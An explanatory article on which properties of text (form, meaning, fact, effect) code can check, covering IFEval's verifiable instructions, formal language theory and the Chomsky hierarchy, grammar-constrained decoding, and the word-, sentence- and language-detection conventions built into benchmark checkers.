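# Syntactic and semantic properties of text, and which of them code can check

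## What it means for code to check an instruction

A simple program can check whether a language model followed some of the instructions it was given. If a user asks for a reply without commas, one line of code can search the reply for a comma. No such line of code exists for checking that a reply apologises without admitting fault, so a person or another language model has to read the reply and understand it. Researchers often describe this as a difference between syntactic properties of text, which are roughly how it is built, and semantic properties, which are roughly what it means.

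The difference matters in practice because developers check very large numbers of replies, both to compare models and to train them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common training method, a model writes many replies, an automatic check scores each one, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that scoring a reply took about 32 milliseconds with fixed rules and about 360 milliseconds with a large language model as judge.

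Papers on the subject split an instruction into a task and a set of constraints, where a constraint is one separately checkable requirement, such as a word limit or a tone. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) write an instruction as x ⊕ C, where x is the task, C = {c₁, …, cₖ} is the set of constraints, and ⊕ means concatenation. A model follows the instruction if its output satisfies every constraint in C. A checker for a constraint c is a fixed program that computes a function f, which takes a text y and returns pass or fail. A person can read the program's code to find out why a text failed.

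The documentation for *IFEval* in Inspect Evals, a collection of model tests that the UK government publishes, gives a typical example. The model must summarize the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with at least three highlighted sections and no commas. One checker searches the reply for commas, one counts highlighted sections and one counts words. None of them checks whether the text is about Raymond, so a 300-word recipe with three highlighted sections and no commas would get full marks.

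A check sometimes needs a result other than pass or fail. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands. It adds the result "not applicable" for cases such as a rule about naming branches in a session that never called for a new branch.

### IFEval and its verifiable instructions

The current discussion of "verifiable" instructions began in November 2023, when *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* introduced the benchmark IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wanted a measurement that anyone could repeat. Human raters were slow and expensive and did not give reproducible scores, and a language model used as a rater could be wrong in ways that nobody had measured. They thought the instructions were part of the problem, because it is unclear what standard a rater should apply to "write with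 a funny tone" or to a request for detailed reasoning that does not overexplain.

So they kept only instructions that a "simple, interpretable, and deterministic program" can check. A deterministic program gives the same result on the same text every time. They ended up with 25 types of instructions in nine groups.

| Group | Types of instruction |
|---|---|
| Keywords | include given words; use a word N times; avoid given words; use a letter N times |
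| Language | write the entire reply in a given language |
| Length | number of paragraphs; of words; of sentences; number of paragraphs plus the first word of one of them |
| Detectable content | add a postscript; include N placeholders in square brackets |
| Detectable format | N bullet points; a title in double angle brackets; one answer from a fixed list; N highlighted sections; N marked sections; JSON (a standard notation for structured data) |
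| Combination | repeat the request before answering; give two replies with a set separator |
| Change of case | all capitals; all lowercase; a set frequency of words in capitals |
| Start and end | finish with an exact phrase; wrap the reply in quotation marks |
| Punctuation | no commas |

Code can check almost all of these by counting things or matching strings of characters, though recognising a language takes more than that. Zhou and colleagues attached one to three of these instructions to ordinary requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand. This gave 541 prompts. One is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, to be answered with the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The sample reply gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. The checker only counts the words, so any other name would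 have scored the same.

GPT-4 followed about 84% of the individual instructions in 2023. Qi and colleagues, who call IFEval the most widely used benchmark of its kind, report 93.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 94.0% for the open model Qwen3-235B. Models have become good at following this sort of instruction, but the scores don't measure whether the summaries were accurate or the jokes funny.

Zhou and colleagues write that very few instructions are completely verifiable. Their example is an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that sentence in bold, the bold markers break the string match, and the checker returns a fail that most people would call wrong. For this reason, they report both a strict and a loose score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains that a definition becomes a specification when people use it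 as the criterion for whether some artefact works. In IFEval, the English instruction is the specification and the checker is an artefact, so the checker can malfunction like any other software.

### Hard and soft constraints

Later papers mostly use the terms hard and soft constraints. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, call a constraint hard if simple rules can verify it, as with length, and soft if it requires semantic judgment, as with style. Zeng and colleagues likewise distinguish "output in JSON format", which deterministic programs can verify, from "maintain a professional tone", which requires semantic understanding. Qi and colleagues come closer to describing the properties themselves, saying that hard constraints concern "syntactic or lexical forms" and soft ones concern semantic content and organisation. But when they explain how they generated their constraints, they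 too separate the two kinds by whether a rule-based approach was feasible.

These definitions sort constraints by the tool that checks them. This is sensible for someone building a training pipeline, who has to send every constraint either to a program or to a judge (a language model asked whether the text complies). But the definitions explain almost nothing about why a rule can check some constraints and not others. If "hard" means "checkable by a rule", then calling a word limit hard only repeats that a rule can check it.

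The labels also vary from paper to paper. *SEIF* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for instruction following, lists word counts, sentence counts, JSON and all-lowercase text as soft constraints, although IFEval lists all four as things code can verify. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) is more careful about what it assigns to code. Its rules allow exact quoted text, explicit numbers and banned punctuation, but exclude theme, metaphor and the passive voice. They also exclude "the introduction should have 60 words". To check that instruction, a program would have to identify where the introduction ends before counting its words.

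In recent datasets, code does a fairly small share of the checking. Deterministic checks cover 13.3% of the verdicts in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, and nearly all the rest involve a language model. Zeng and colleagues classify 22.3% of the constraints in Peng and colleagues' training set as hard. Neither number measures how many constraints code *could* check. Peng and colleagues, for instance, wrote code only for length, format and keywords and sent everything else to a judge.

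### A reply to an angry customer

It is more informative to sort constraints by what settles them. Suppose a shop sends out a kettle, the kettle arrives broken, and the customer writes an angry email. The shop asks a language model for a reply that must

- (a) have 120 to 150 words,
- (b) contain no commas,
- (c) apologise without admitting fault,
- (d) state the refund deadline correctly, and
- (e) leave her willing to remain a customer.

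Constraints (a) and (b) are **properties of form**. Whether a reply meets them depends only on its characters and on agreed conventions about what counts as a word or a comma. In Python, the check for (b) is `"," not in reply`. The check for (a) is `120 <= len(reply.split()) <= 150`, where `split` divides the text at whitespace. The programmer writes the conventions into the code, so the checker needs only the reply as input.

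Constraint (c) is a **property of meaning** because it depends on what a competent reader would take the text to state or imply. "I am sorry that your week began with a broken kettle" and "I am sorry that we packed the kettle so badly" open with the same words of apology, but only the second admits that the shop did something wrong. A list of forbidden phrases would be little help, because "a stronger box would have prevented this" can admit as much without any word for blame. Besides the words of the reply, a checker would need the reader's knowledge of English and of how people accept and avoid responsibility.

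Constraint (d) is a **property of fact**: it depends on how the world is. Suppose the shop gives refunds for 30 days after delivery and the reply names 14 March as the last day. The reply is correct if the kettle arrived on 12 February in a non-leap year, but wrong if it arrived on 5 February. No function of the reply alone can return the right verdict in both cases, so the checker also needs the delivery record and the refund policy. It also has to work out which date in the reply is supposed to be the deadline, which is a small question of meaning.

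*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), a method for adapting training prompts, includes a test that separates meaning from fact. Before a new constraint goes into a prompt, a reviewing step checks whether a judge could settle compliance from the instruction and response alone, without looking anything up or using specialist knowledge. Constraint (c) passes this test and (d) fails it, but (d) would pass if the shop had written the deadline into the instruction, because the judge could then compare two dates in the text. Whether the shop wrote down the right date would still be a question of fact.

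Constraint (e) is a **property of effect**, one that depends on what happens when somebody reads the text, or when a machine runs it or acts on it. The evidence is what the customer does over the following months, so it does not exist yet when the reply is checked. A reply that keeps one customer may lose another, so a checker that had to answer immediately would have to predict what this particular customer will do.

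### Three senses of "syntactic" and "semantic"

"Syntactic" and "semantic" have different technical meanings in linguistics, logic and computing, and people tend to mix these meanings when they argue about what code can check.

The linguistic sense is the closest to the sorting above. *CSE 675, Spring 2000*, a university course handout (Rapaport, 2000), explains it using the work of the philosopher Charles Morris, who in 1938 divided the study of signs into syntax, semantics and pragmatics. Syntax covers relations among the marks themselves: which marks are parts of others, which combinations are legal, and which marks can be derived from others. Semantics covers relations between marks and other things, traditionally their meanings, and pragmatics covers relations between marks and the people who interpret them. In Morris's scheme, properties of form belong to syntax and properties of effect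 belong mostly to pragmatics. Properties of meaning and fact both belong to semantics, although a checker needs different things to check each.

Syntactic properties are not always easy for code to check. Whether a sentence is in the passive voice is a syntactic question, but it is one of the questions that *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* does not use Python to check.

In logic, the contrast is between derivation and truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) explains, a formal language is a collection of strings with no meaning of its own. A deductive system supplies rules for writing down new strings from old ones, such as "A" from "A & B", and one can apply such a rule without knowing what A and B stand for. An argument is derivable if the rules lead from its premises to its conclusion. It is valid if no interpretation of the symbols makes the premises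 true and the conclusion false. Derivability is syntactic and validity is semantic, but in classical first-order logic an argument is derivable exactly when it is valid. A semantic property can therefore sometimes have an exact syntactic counterpart, which is a reason not to assume that "semantic" means "uncheckable".

In computing, the syntax of a program is its text and its semantics is what it does when it runs. "Contains a loop" is a syntactic property of a program, and "never prints a comma" is a semantic one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computer science describes two standard ways to define a program's semantics. One uses rules to determine the result each program evaluates to, and the other assigns each program a mathematical object, such as a function. Both make the meaning of a program exact, but nobody has an equally exact account of what it means to admit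 fault.

The later arguments use "syntactic" and "semantic" in different senses. The theory of formal languages, which explains why code can count words and match patterns, deals with syntax in Morris's sense, as relations among characters. Rice's theorem, a 1951 result about the limits of automatic program analysis, is about semantics in the computing sense and does not apply directly to an apology. Arguments about tone, implication and factual accuracy in ordinary prose use the linguistic sense of "semantic", while arguments about a text's effect on its reader belong to pragmatics. Machine-checkable proofs depend on the logical sense, because they let a program confirm a truth by inspecting a derivation.

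### Decidable and semi-decidable

The theory of computation has precise terms for what a program can check in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) defines them for sets of numbers, but they also apply to texts because one can encode any text as a number.

A set of texts is **decidable** if some program always halts and correctly answers whether any given text belongs to the set. For example, the set of texts without commas is decidable because a program can read a text from start to end, answering no if it finds a comma and yes if it reaches the end without finding one.

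A set is **semi-decidable** if some program answers yes for every member and, for every non-member, either answers no or runs forever. The set of computer programs that eventually stop is semi-decidable, because a checker can run a program and answer yes if it stops. But a program still running after a week may stop the next day or never, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no checker can give the right yes-or-no answer in every case. The encyclopedia gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. For more than three centuries, no mathematician could have said whether that program would stop. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never does.

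First-order logic has examples of both decidable and semi-decidable sets. The set of correct proofs is decidable because a program can check each line of a string against the axioms and rules. The set of valid formulas is only semi-decidable. A program can generate every string in order of length, keep those that are proofs, and stop when one ends in the formula, but it may run forever if the formula is not valid.

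"Decidable" means only that a suitable program exists. The program may be too slow to be practical, and perhaps nobody knows how to write it. The term also assumes a definite set of texts that satisfy the constraint. Constraints (a) and (b) each define such a set once the shop decides what counts as a word and a comma. For (c), competent readers would first have to agree about the borderline apologies. For (d), the set of correct replies changes with the delivery date.

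## Properties of form as formal languages

A constraint on form divides all possible texts into those that satisfy it and those that don't, and formal language theory studies such divisions. The theory starts from a finite alphabet, usually written Σ, which here can be the set of all characters a model can produce. A string is a finite sequence of characters from Σ, and a language is any set of strings. Noam Chomsky defined a language this way in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956). For example, the set of all strings without a comma and the set of all strings of 120 to 150 words are both languages.

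A constraint defines a formal language L, the set of texts that satisfy it. Checking a text y means testing whether y ∈ L. Formal language theory ranks languages by the kind of memory a machine needs for this test.

### The Chomsky hierarchy

The ranking goes back to Chomsky's *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959), which places more and more restrictions on grammars. The least restricted grammars are as powerful as any computer program, and their languages are the semi-decidable sets. The most restricted grammars are equivalent to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and no other memory, and their languages are called regular. Between these extremes are the context-free languages, which also require a stack (a pile where the machine can reach only the top item), and the context-sensitive languages, which require working memory proportional to the length of the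 text.

| Constraint | Lowest level that contains it | What a checker stores as it reads |
|---|---|---|
| No commas | regular | whether a comma has appeared |
| Use a given word at least N times | regular | a count that stops at N |
| Repeat this request, then answer | regular | the position reached in the request |
| Correctly nested brackets, as in JSON | context-free | a stack of the brackets still open |
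| Two different replies with a separator | context-free | a stack and one character |
| The same reply twice with a separator | context-sensitive | the whole first reply |
| No word used twice | context-sensitive | every word so far |

Most of the 25 instruction types in IFEval are regular. An automaton for a keyword tracks how much of the keyword it has just matched, and one for "fewer than 487 words" needs several hundred states because it has to count up to 487. Programmers usually write such tests as regular expressions, a pattern notation that in its strict form describes exactly the regular languages.

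No finite automaton can check that brackets nested to any depth match. Suppose an automaton with 100 states accepted exactly the strings made of some number of opening brackets followed by the same number of closing brackets. Among the counts from 1 to 101, there must be two, say 40 and 70, that leave it in the same state after it reads that many opening brackets, because it has only 100 states. From that state it treats both cases alike, so if it accepts 40 opening brackets followed by 40 closing ones, it also wrongly accepts 70 followed by 40. The argument works for any fixed number of states. A program with a stack can do the check by adding an item for every opening bracket, removing one for every closing bracket, and accepting if the stack is empty at the end. Checking JSON requires a stack because its lists and objects can contain further lists and objects to any depth. Chomsky found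 the same nesting in English sentences of the form "if S₁, then S₂", where S₁ can itself be an if-then sentence, and concluded that no finite automaton describes English.

A stack returns items in reverse order, so it can compare a string with its mirror image but not with a copy of itself. The copy language, the set of all strings ww formed by writing a string w twice, is not context-free.

A finite automaton can check IFEval's instruction to repeat the request word for word before answering, because whoever runs the checker already has the request. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples asks for a funny name for a time zone that runs 5 minutes and 28 seconds ahead of UTC, and the reply has to begin with that request. An automaton with about one state per character can test whether the reply starts with that string. The copy language would be relevant only if a single automaton had to read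 the request and reply as one long string, for every possible request.

IFEval also asks for two different replies separated by a row of asterisks. A machine only has to find one position where the replies disagree, or find that one is longer, to show that they differ. It can use a stack to hold the count up to that position if it may guess where to look, which the definition of this level allows. Requiring two identical replies instead gives the copy language again, with a separator in the middle.

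A finite automaton can't check "no word used twice" if words may have any length. There are then infinitely many possible first words but only finitely many states, so two different words, x and y, must lead to the same state. If the next word is x, the automaton must either accept both "x x", which breaks the rule, and "y x", which doesn't, or reject both. An automaton with a stack can't check the rule either. Python can still do it in one line, `len(set(words)) == len(words)`, because its memory has no such limit. Ordinary code can easily check even the hardest constraints in the table.

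### A worked automaton

One example is the instruction "use the word AI at least twice and use no commas". To keep the automaton small, we assume that another program has already split the text into words and punctuation marks, so each item the automaton reads is the word "AI", a comma, or something else.

The first half of the instruction needs three states, for no "AI" so far, one, and two or more. The second half needs two, for no comma so far and at least one. A single machine can test both halves at once if each of its states pairs a state from the first half with one from the second. *Regular Expressions and Product Construction* (University of Illinois lecture notes, 2009) describes this as running two automata together, with states that record the state of each. Here that gives 3 × 2 = 6 states. The three pairs that include a comma can be merged into one because any text with a comma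 fails, which leaves four states.

| State | Next item is "AI" | Next item is a comma | Next item is anything else | Pass if the text ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (start) | One | Failed | Zero | no |
| One | Two | Failed | One | no |
| Two | Two | Failed | Two | yes |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | no |

The machine goes from Zero to One at the first "AI" in "AI helps AI", stays at One for "helps", and goes to Two at the second "AI", so the text passes. It goes to Failed at the comma in "AI, then AI" and stays there.

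The machine needs at least four states because, for any two of them, some continuation should pass from one and fail from the other. For example, adding a single "AI" passes from One and fails from Zero, so a smaller machine could not merge those two states.

The same six pairs also work for "or". For "at least two uses of AI or no commas", a pair passes when either half passes. The two pairs with two or more uses of "AI" can then be merged, because a comma no longer matters there, which leaves five states. "Not" is simpler, because it only requires swapping the passing and failing states. The University of Scranton's *Closure Properties of Regular (Finite-state) Languages* proves that this swap gives an automaton for the opposite constraint. Regular constraints therefore stay regular when they are combined with "and" or "or", or negated with "not".

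Any two checkers that always halt, not just automata, can be combined by running both and applying "and" to their verdicts. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines very different kinds of checks. Its system uses a language model to translate an instruction into a logical formula, writes Python to check constraints such as keywords, uses a judge for constraints such as tone, and passes all the verdicts to a solver that evaluates the formula. These verdicts concern one reply at a time, but we can also use an automaton to answer questions about all texts at once.

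The most useful of these questions is whether any text could pass. To answer it, code can build one automaton for all the constraints and delete every state that no text can reach. If no passing state is left, the constraints contradict each other, as "AI at least twice" and "AI at most once" do, and no model could satisfy them.

The test finds only strict contradictions. Zhou and colleagues worried about prompts that ask for an essay with five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words. An automaton would report no conflict there, since five paragraphs of three words each would pass. The trouble is that nobody would call the result an essay, and that is a question of meaning. The test works the other way too: valid JSON without commas sounds impossible, but an object with a single entry satisfies both constraints. (The method still applies in that case, because combining a context-free constraint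 with a regular one gives a context-free constraint. With two context-free constraints, no program can always tell whether they conflict.)

Combining the automata for several constraints into one can produce an automaton too large to be practical. Combining two automata with n₁ and n₂ states gives one with on the order of n₁ × n₂ states (lecture slides, Technical University of Munich, 2014). Ten constraints with 100 states each could need 100¹⁰ states, or 10²⁰. Running ten checkers one after another takes only as much work as ten small checks, so it is the sensible way to score a reply.

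### Every finite set is regular

The arguments against finite automata all rely on texts having no maximum length. But a developer always sets a maximum length for replies, and a finite alphabet allows only finitely many texts up to that length. Every finite set of texts is regular, because an automaton can contain a separate path for each member.

Under a length limit, correctly nested brackets, the copy language and "no word used twice" are all regular. So is any other set of texts, including replies under 150 words that apologise without admitting fault, if readers could agree on which replies belong. A list of those replies would be a correct checker, but somebody would have to judge them all first.

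Under a length limit, the hierarchy is still useful as a measure of how large a recognizer must be, rather than whether one exists. Savitch, in *Why It Might Pay To Assume That Languages Are Infinite*, works out how a length limit affects this size. Take strings of the form wcw, where w consists of 0s and 1s and has at most n characters. After reading w, a finite automaton has to be in a different state for each possible w, since otherwise it would accept some string xcy in which x and y differ. It needs another such set of states after the c. For n = 20 that comes to more than four million states, and for n = 300 to more than 10⁹⁰. A one-line program that splits the string at c and compares the halves works for every n.

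A limit on length can even make a simple checker larger. An automaton with two states can test whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Savitch shows that if the string may also have at most n characters, the automaton needs at least n + 1 states, because it must count the length as well. Chomsky had made the general point in 1956 that a cap on sentence length makes a finite-state grammar of English possible, because a list of the allowed sentences is such a grammar, but that it would be too complex to be of much use.

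For real texts, then, the hierarchy shows how large a checker of a given kind has to be and whether a person could read it, but not whether one exists. Checking "no word used twice" with a vocabulary of 1,000 words takes an automaton with more than 10³⁰⁰ states, one for each set of words already used. The Python version is short because it uses a better kind of memory. For the apology, nobody has found a short program with any kind of memory, and the hierarchy doesn't help find one.

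### LexInstructEval

IFEval has a separate piece of code for each of its 25 instruction types. *LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small formal grammar for writing constraints. Every rule has three parts: a procedure that locates something in the reply, a relation such as "equals" or "contains", and a value to compare it with.

Consider "the last sentence of the second paragraph must have exactly 12 words". The procedure is: take paragraph 2, take its last sentence, count the words. The relation is "equals" and the value is 12. The checking engine works in three stages:

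1. It narrows the reply down step by step, from the whole answer to the paragraph to the sentence.
2. It turns what it has found into either a number, if the rule asks for a count, or a piece of text.
3. It compares that number or text with the value. If the rule covers several items, such as every paragraph, a single failure fails the rule.

The grammar also excludes meaningless rules. It applies relations such as "greater than" only to counts, so it cannot generate a rule that a sentence must be greater than 5. Ren and colleagues also excluded roundabout rules that restate simpler ones. After the automatic filters, a language model checked the instructions for contradictions and awkward wording, and human annotators reviewed the rest. This produced 2,475 instructions, about half in English and half in Chinese. The engine agreed with human experts on 97% of a sample of 500 verdicts.

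Given simple conventions for where words and sentences end, these rules define regular languages, because the value in each rule is fixed in advance and the levels of text nest only to a limited depth. A rule that the last sentence must repeat the first doesn't fit the format, because it requires comparing two parts of the reply.

Models often failed to follow these rules, even though code can check them easily. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, satisfied 70.2% of the instructions and 49.8% of those graded hard. Qwen3-235B scored 34.6%, compared with 94.0% on IFEval in Qi and colleagues' tests, although the model versions and scoring may differ between the two studies. In the two models that Ren and colleagues examined closely, adding another level inside one rule usually lowered accuracy more than adding another rule. A constraint's place in the hierarchy is therefore a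 poor predictor of how hard it is for a model to follow. A program can easily count the words in a particular sentence of a finished text, but a model has to plan the sentence as it writes.

### Grammar-constrained decoding

A checker normally runs on a finished reply. If the constraint is a formal language, a developer can also apply it while the model is writing, which prevents the model from producing a reply that violates it. This is called grammar-constrained decoding, a type of constrained decoding.

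A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Let L be the language that the output must belong to and s the text so far. At each step:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. For each candidate token t, a program called the constrainer tests whether s followed by t is the beginning of at least one string in L.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every token that fails the test to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one.
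4. The decoder picks a token from those that remain and adds it to s. It may pick the token that ends the text only if s already belongs to L.

Step 2 tests whether the text is in the prefix language of L. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) defines this language as Lᵖ = {s | ∃s′ : s ∘ s′ ∈ L}, where ∘ joins two strings. An ordinary checker for L can't do this test. A JSON checker, for example, would reject `{"name": "Gam` as invalid, although the text could still become valid.

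For a regular language, the prefix test is easy. In the four-state automaton above, a text can still pass unless the automaton is in Failed. The decoder therefore blocks every token that contains a comma, and it blocks the end of the text until the automaton reaches Two. But it never forces the model to write "AI", so a model that keeps choosing other words can run out of tokens before the automaton reaches Two. The guarantee therefore holds only if the model finishes the text.

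Another difficulty is that tokens don't match the symbols of a grammar. One token may contain a closing quotation mark, a bracket and a comma, and the same string may be split into tokens in several ways. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, solved this for regular languages by treating tokenization as part of the automaton problem.

### Types and other properties of programs

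Context-free grammars can guarantee that a program has its brackets and keywords in the right places, but models make few errors of this kind. In Mündler and colleagues' tests on the programming language TypeScript, 6% of compilation errors were syntax errors and the other 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that requires text. Context-free grammars can't in general express typing rules, partly because each use of a variable has to match an earlier declaration. Since names can have any length, matching them is much the same problem as recognizing the copy language.

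Their constrainer therefore records the declared variables and their types. In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` takes text. A grammar would allow a comma next, but the argument would still be a number. The constrainer searches for operations that convert a number to text, finds `.toString()`, and allows it. This method cut compilation errors by more than half. When models wrote new code or translated existing code, it also raised the share of programs that passed their tests by 3.5% to 5.5% relative to ordinary decoding.

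In *ChopChop*, Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a framework that lets users program such constraints themselves. In their introductory example, the output must be a sum of odd integers with an even total. After `1+2`, the decoder has to block `+`, because that would make 2, an even number, one of the integers in the sum. It can allow another `2`, because `1+221` is still possible. They used the framework to enforce type safety and to make a program equivalent to a reference program under a given set of rewriting rules.

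They also point out that the prefix test can be undecidable even when a program can check every finished text. The test is then only semi-decidable, because a search through the continuations of s may run forever if none works. Constrainers for rich properties therefore have to approximate the test.

This problem arose in practice in *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, October 2026), which constrains C programs so that they never divide by zero, use a variable before giving it a value, or follow a pointer that leads nowhere. The system sends each query to an automatic solver with a limit of five seconds, and between 22% and 25% of the queries ran out of time. When that happened, the system let the model continue, since a later query might settle the matter. In one program, it allowed access to an array because an earlier line checked that the array existed, and it blocked the access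 when the researchers deleted that line. Some partial programs had no valid continuation. Once the model had written the asterisk that C uses to follow a pointer, it needed a pointer already known to be safe, and usually there was none.

### The limits of constrained decoding

Researchers disagree about whether type constraints help at all. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) ran Mündler and colleagues' constrainer on the same six models, ten times per setting. Ordinary decoding produced significantly more programs that passed their tests than constrained decoding did in 22 of 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature (a setting for randomness). For Qwen-2.5-32B on one benchmark at the lowest temperature, 82.3% of programs passed without the constraint and 72.3% passed with it.

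They attribute this to the constrainer accepting too small a language. It doesn't support some legal features of TypeScript, such as calling a function that the program defines further down. The constrainer would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that one model wrote without constraints. In one task, the model was about to call `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined later. The constrainer blocked the name after `is`, so the model wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether something is not a number. The resulting program had correct types but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model looped until it ran out of time.

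Repeated runs and significance tests support this result, but it is evidence against incomplete constrainers more than against constrained decoding itself. When Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and a constrainer that accepted all of it, constrained decoding outperformed ordinary decoding by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. When they removed features from the constrainer, performance fell by as much as 97%.

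Even a perfect constrainer ensures only that the output belongs to L. *Projectional Decoding* (2026) reports tests in which Qwen3 models wrote short programs under constraints on both syntax and meaning in the computing sense. With both constraints, at least 73% of the programs were valid at every model size, compared with at most 61% with syntax constraints alone, but the best accuracy on the task was 40%.

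For the shop with the broken kettle, constrained decoding could guarantee a reply without commas, and it could make the model stop at 150 words, though perhaps in the middle of a sentence. It could also require a date in a particular place, but it could guarantee the correct date only if someone had written that date into the grammar.

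## Conventions hidden inside surface checks

A formal language is an exact set of texts, but an instruction in English doesn't specify one. To check "at most 150 words", somebody has to decide what counts as a word and write a predicate, which is a test that a program can compute for any text. Writing even a one-line predicate requires interpretation. The checker applies the predicate exactly, but the predicate may differ from what the person giving the instruction meant.

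A false pass occurs when a text passes the check but a competent reader would not accept it as following the instruction. A false failure occurs when the reader would accept the text but it fails the check. Both errors occur in IFEval, although its constraints are about as simple as they could be.

### Word counts

The check on the kettle reply counted words by splitting the text at whitespace. In a copy of IFEval's code on Hugging Face, the word-counting function instead counts matches of the regular expression `\w+`, which are unbroken runs of letters, digits and underscores. Any other character, such as a hyphen or an apostrophe, ends the word.

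| Text | Words when split at whitespace | Words under IFEval's rule |
|---|---|---|
| don't | 1 | 2 |
| well-known | 1 | 2 |
| tea – or coffee | 4 | 3 |
| x=y=1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 我喜欢猫 (Chinese for "I like cats") | 1 | 1 |
| हिन्दी (the word "Hindi" in Hindi) | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the reply to the customer has 145 words when split at whitespace, and ten of them are contractions such as "we're". IFEval's rule counts each contraction as two words, for a total of 155, so the reply meets the 150-word limit only when split at whitespace. The shop's instruction doesn't specify which convention applies, and the model writing the reply can't find out.

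Other software counts words differently. Claris' *WordCount*, a function in a database program, returns 3 for "x=y=1.5". The counter in Docs.rs' *lucid-lint 0.2.3* counts "don't" as one word but the French "c'est" as two, because the "c'" stands for a full word. None of these rules is wrong, and they give similar totals in ordinary English prose, so the choice mostly matters for replies close to the word limit.

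### Sentence counts and lists

IFEval's code counts sentences using Punkt, a statistical tool with a model for English. Punkt must determine whether each full stop ends a sentence, because English also uses full stops in abbreviations. Its model contains patterns from a large body of English text, such as which short words are nearly always followed by a full stop.

Other splitters rely on lists. Koehn and Schroeder's *Europarl v6 Preprocessing Tools* describes one with a list of words, such as "Mr.", whose full stop does not end a sentence. Lists don't settle every case. According to the manual for Debian's *Lingua::EN::Sentence*, the program can't detect the end of a sentence that finishes with "the answer is X.", because a single letter with a full stop looks like an initial.

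Lists cause a bigger problem. Punkt looks for sentence endings only at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and it ignores line breaks. If a model writes a recipe as eight steps on eight lines without full stops, the checker counts one sentence. A reader might count eight, or might say that a list of steps has no sentences.

Kraishan (2026) measured how lost list boundaries change sentence counts in real documents, using *PlainPairs*, a collection of US prescription medicine labels that pairs the text written for prescribers with the text written for patients. The public bulk files store each section of a label as one long string, so list items run together and headings run into the paragraphs below them. For many of the labels, a second public source keeps headings, paragraphs and list items separate. A program counts a median of 134 sentences per patient guide when it uses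 this structure, and 98 when it uses the flattened string.

One of Kraishan's rules flags long sentences. In the flattened text, only 8 of 20 flagged sentences were actually long, because the program treated runs of list items as single sentences. When it read sentences from the document structure, 19 of 20 were right. The difficulty was identifying where sentences begin and end, not counting their words. A single reader judged these small samples, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is wide.

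The error affects any measure that depends on sentence counts. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a text suits, adds 0.39 of a grade for every extra word in the average sentence. Counting 98 sentences instead of 134 in an 1,800-word guide raises the average from 13.4 to 18.4 words per sentence and the grade by about 1.9. Kraishan found a median rise of 1.94 grades.

Checks on list items need conventions too. IFEval's code counts a line as a bullet point if it starts with a single asterisk or with a hyphen. Many models draw a horizontal rule by writing three hyphens on a separate line. The code therefore counts four bullet points in a reply that has three bullet points and one such rule, and the reply fails an instruction to use exactly three.

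Sometimes the code leaves out part of an instruction when that part has no obvious true-or-false test. Zhou and colleagues' published list of instructions includes "around N sentences", but the code supports only "less than" and "at least". To check "around ten", someone would have to decide whether eight is close enough.

### Response language

To check the instruction to write the entire reply in one language, the code calls langdetect, which compares letter sequences in the text with statistical profiles of known languages. The reply passes if langdetect ranks the requested language first. Such tools produce probabilities, as Google's *Language detection guide* explains for a different program, and a developer has to decide how to turn those into a pass or a fail.

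IFEval's check for response language is looser than its instruction, which says that "no other language is allowed". A long French reply with one English sentence in the middle passes because langdetect still ranks French first. The code also passes any text for which langdetect returns an error. A reply made up only of digits causes this error because it has no letters to compare, so it passes whatever language the user asked for.

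Langdetect also uses random sampling, so it can give different answers on different runs for a short or mixed text unless the user sets the random seed. Zhou and colleagues wanted simple, interpretable and deterministic programs, and the language check doesn't fully meet those criteria. A reader of IFEval's code can see that it calls langdetect, but not why langdetect classified a particular text as Portuguese.

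### Surface checks in other languages

IFEval's code lists 30 response languages, including Japanese, Thai and Hindi, but its rules for words and sentences suit English. Chinese, Japanese and Thai writers don't put spaces between words. The `\w+` rule counts all the Chinese text between two punctuation marks as one word. A 600-character essay might count as 40 words, so it would fail "at least 300 words" and pass "fewer than 100". The counter in HexDocs' *textmetrics/count* also treats unspaced Chinese as one word, and its documentation describes the rules as tuned for English.

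A word count based on Python's `\w+` is too high for Hindi text. Hindi script writes many vowels as marks attached to a consonant, and `\w` doesn't match those marks, so they split one word into several.

A word segmenter, a program that divides unspaced text into words, can help code count Chinese words, but the count depends on the segmenter's conventions. One segmenter may treat 北京大学 (Peking University) as a single word and another as two. Chinese teachers and editors usually avoid the question by setting length limits in characters. If a translator turns "300 words" into "300 characters", the instruction reads naturally in Chinese, but the required text is much shorter.

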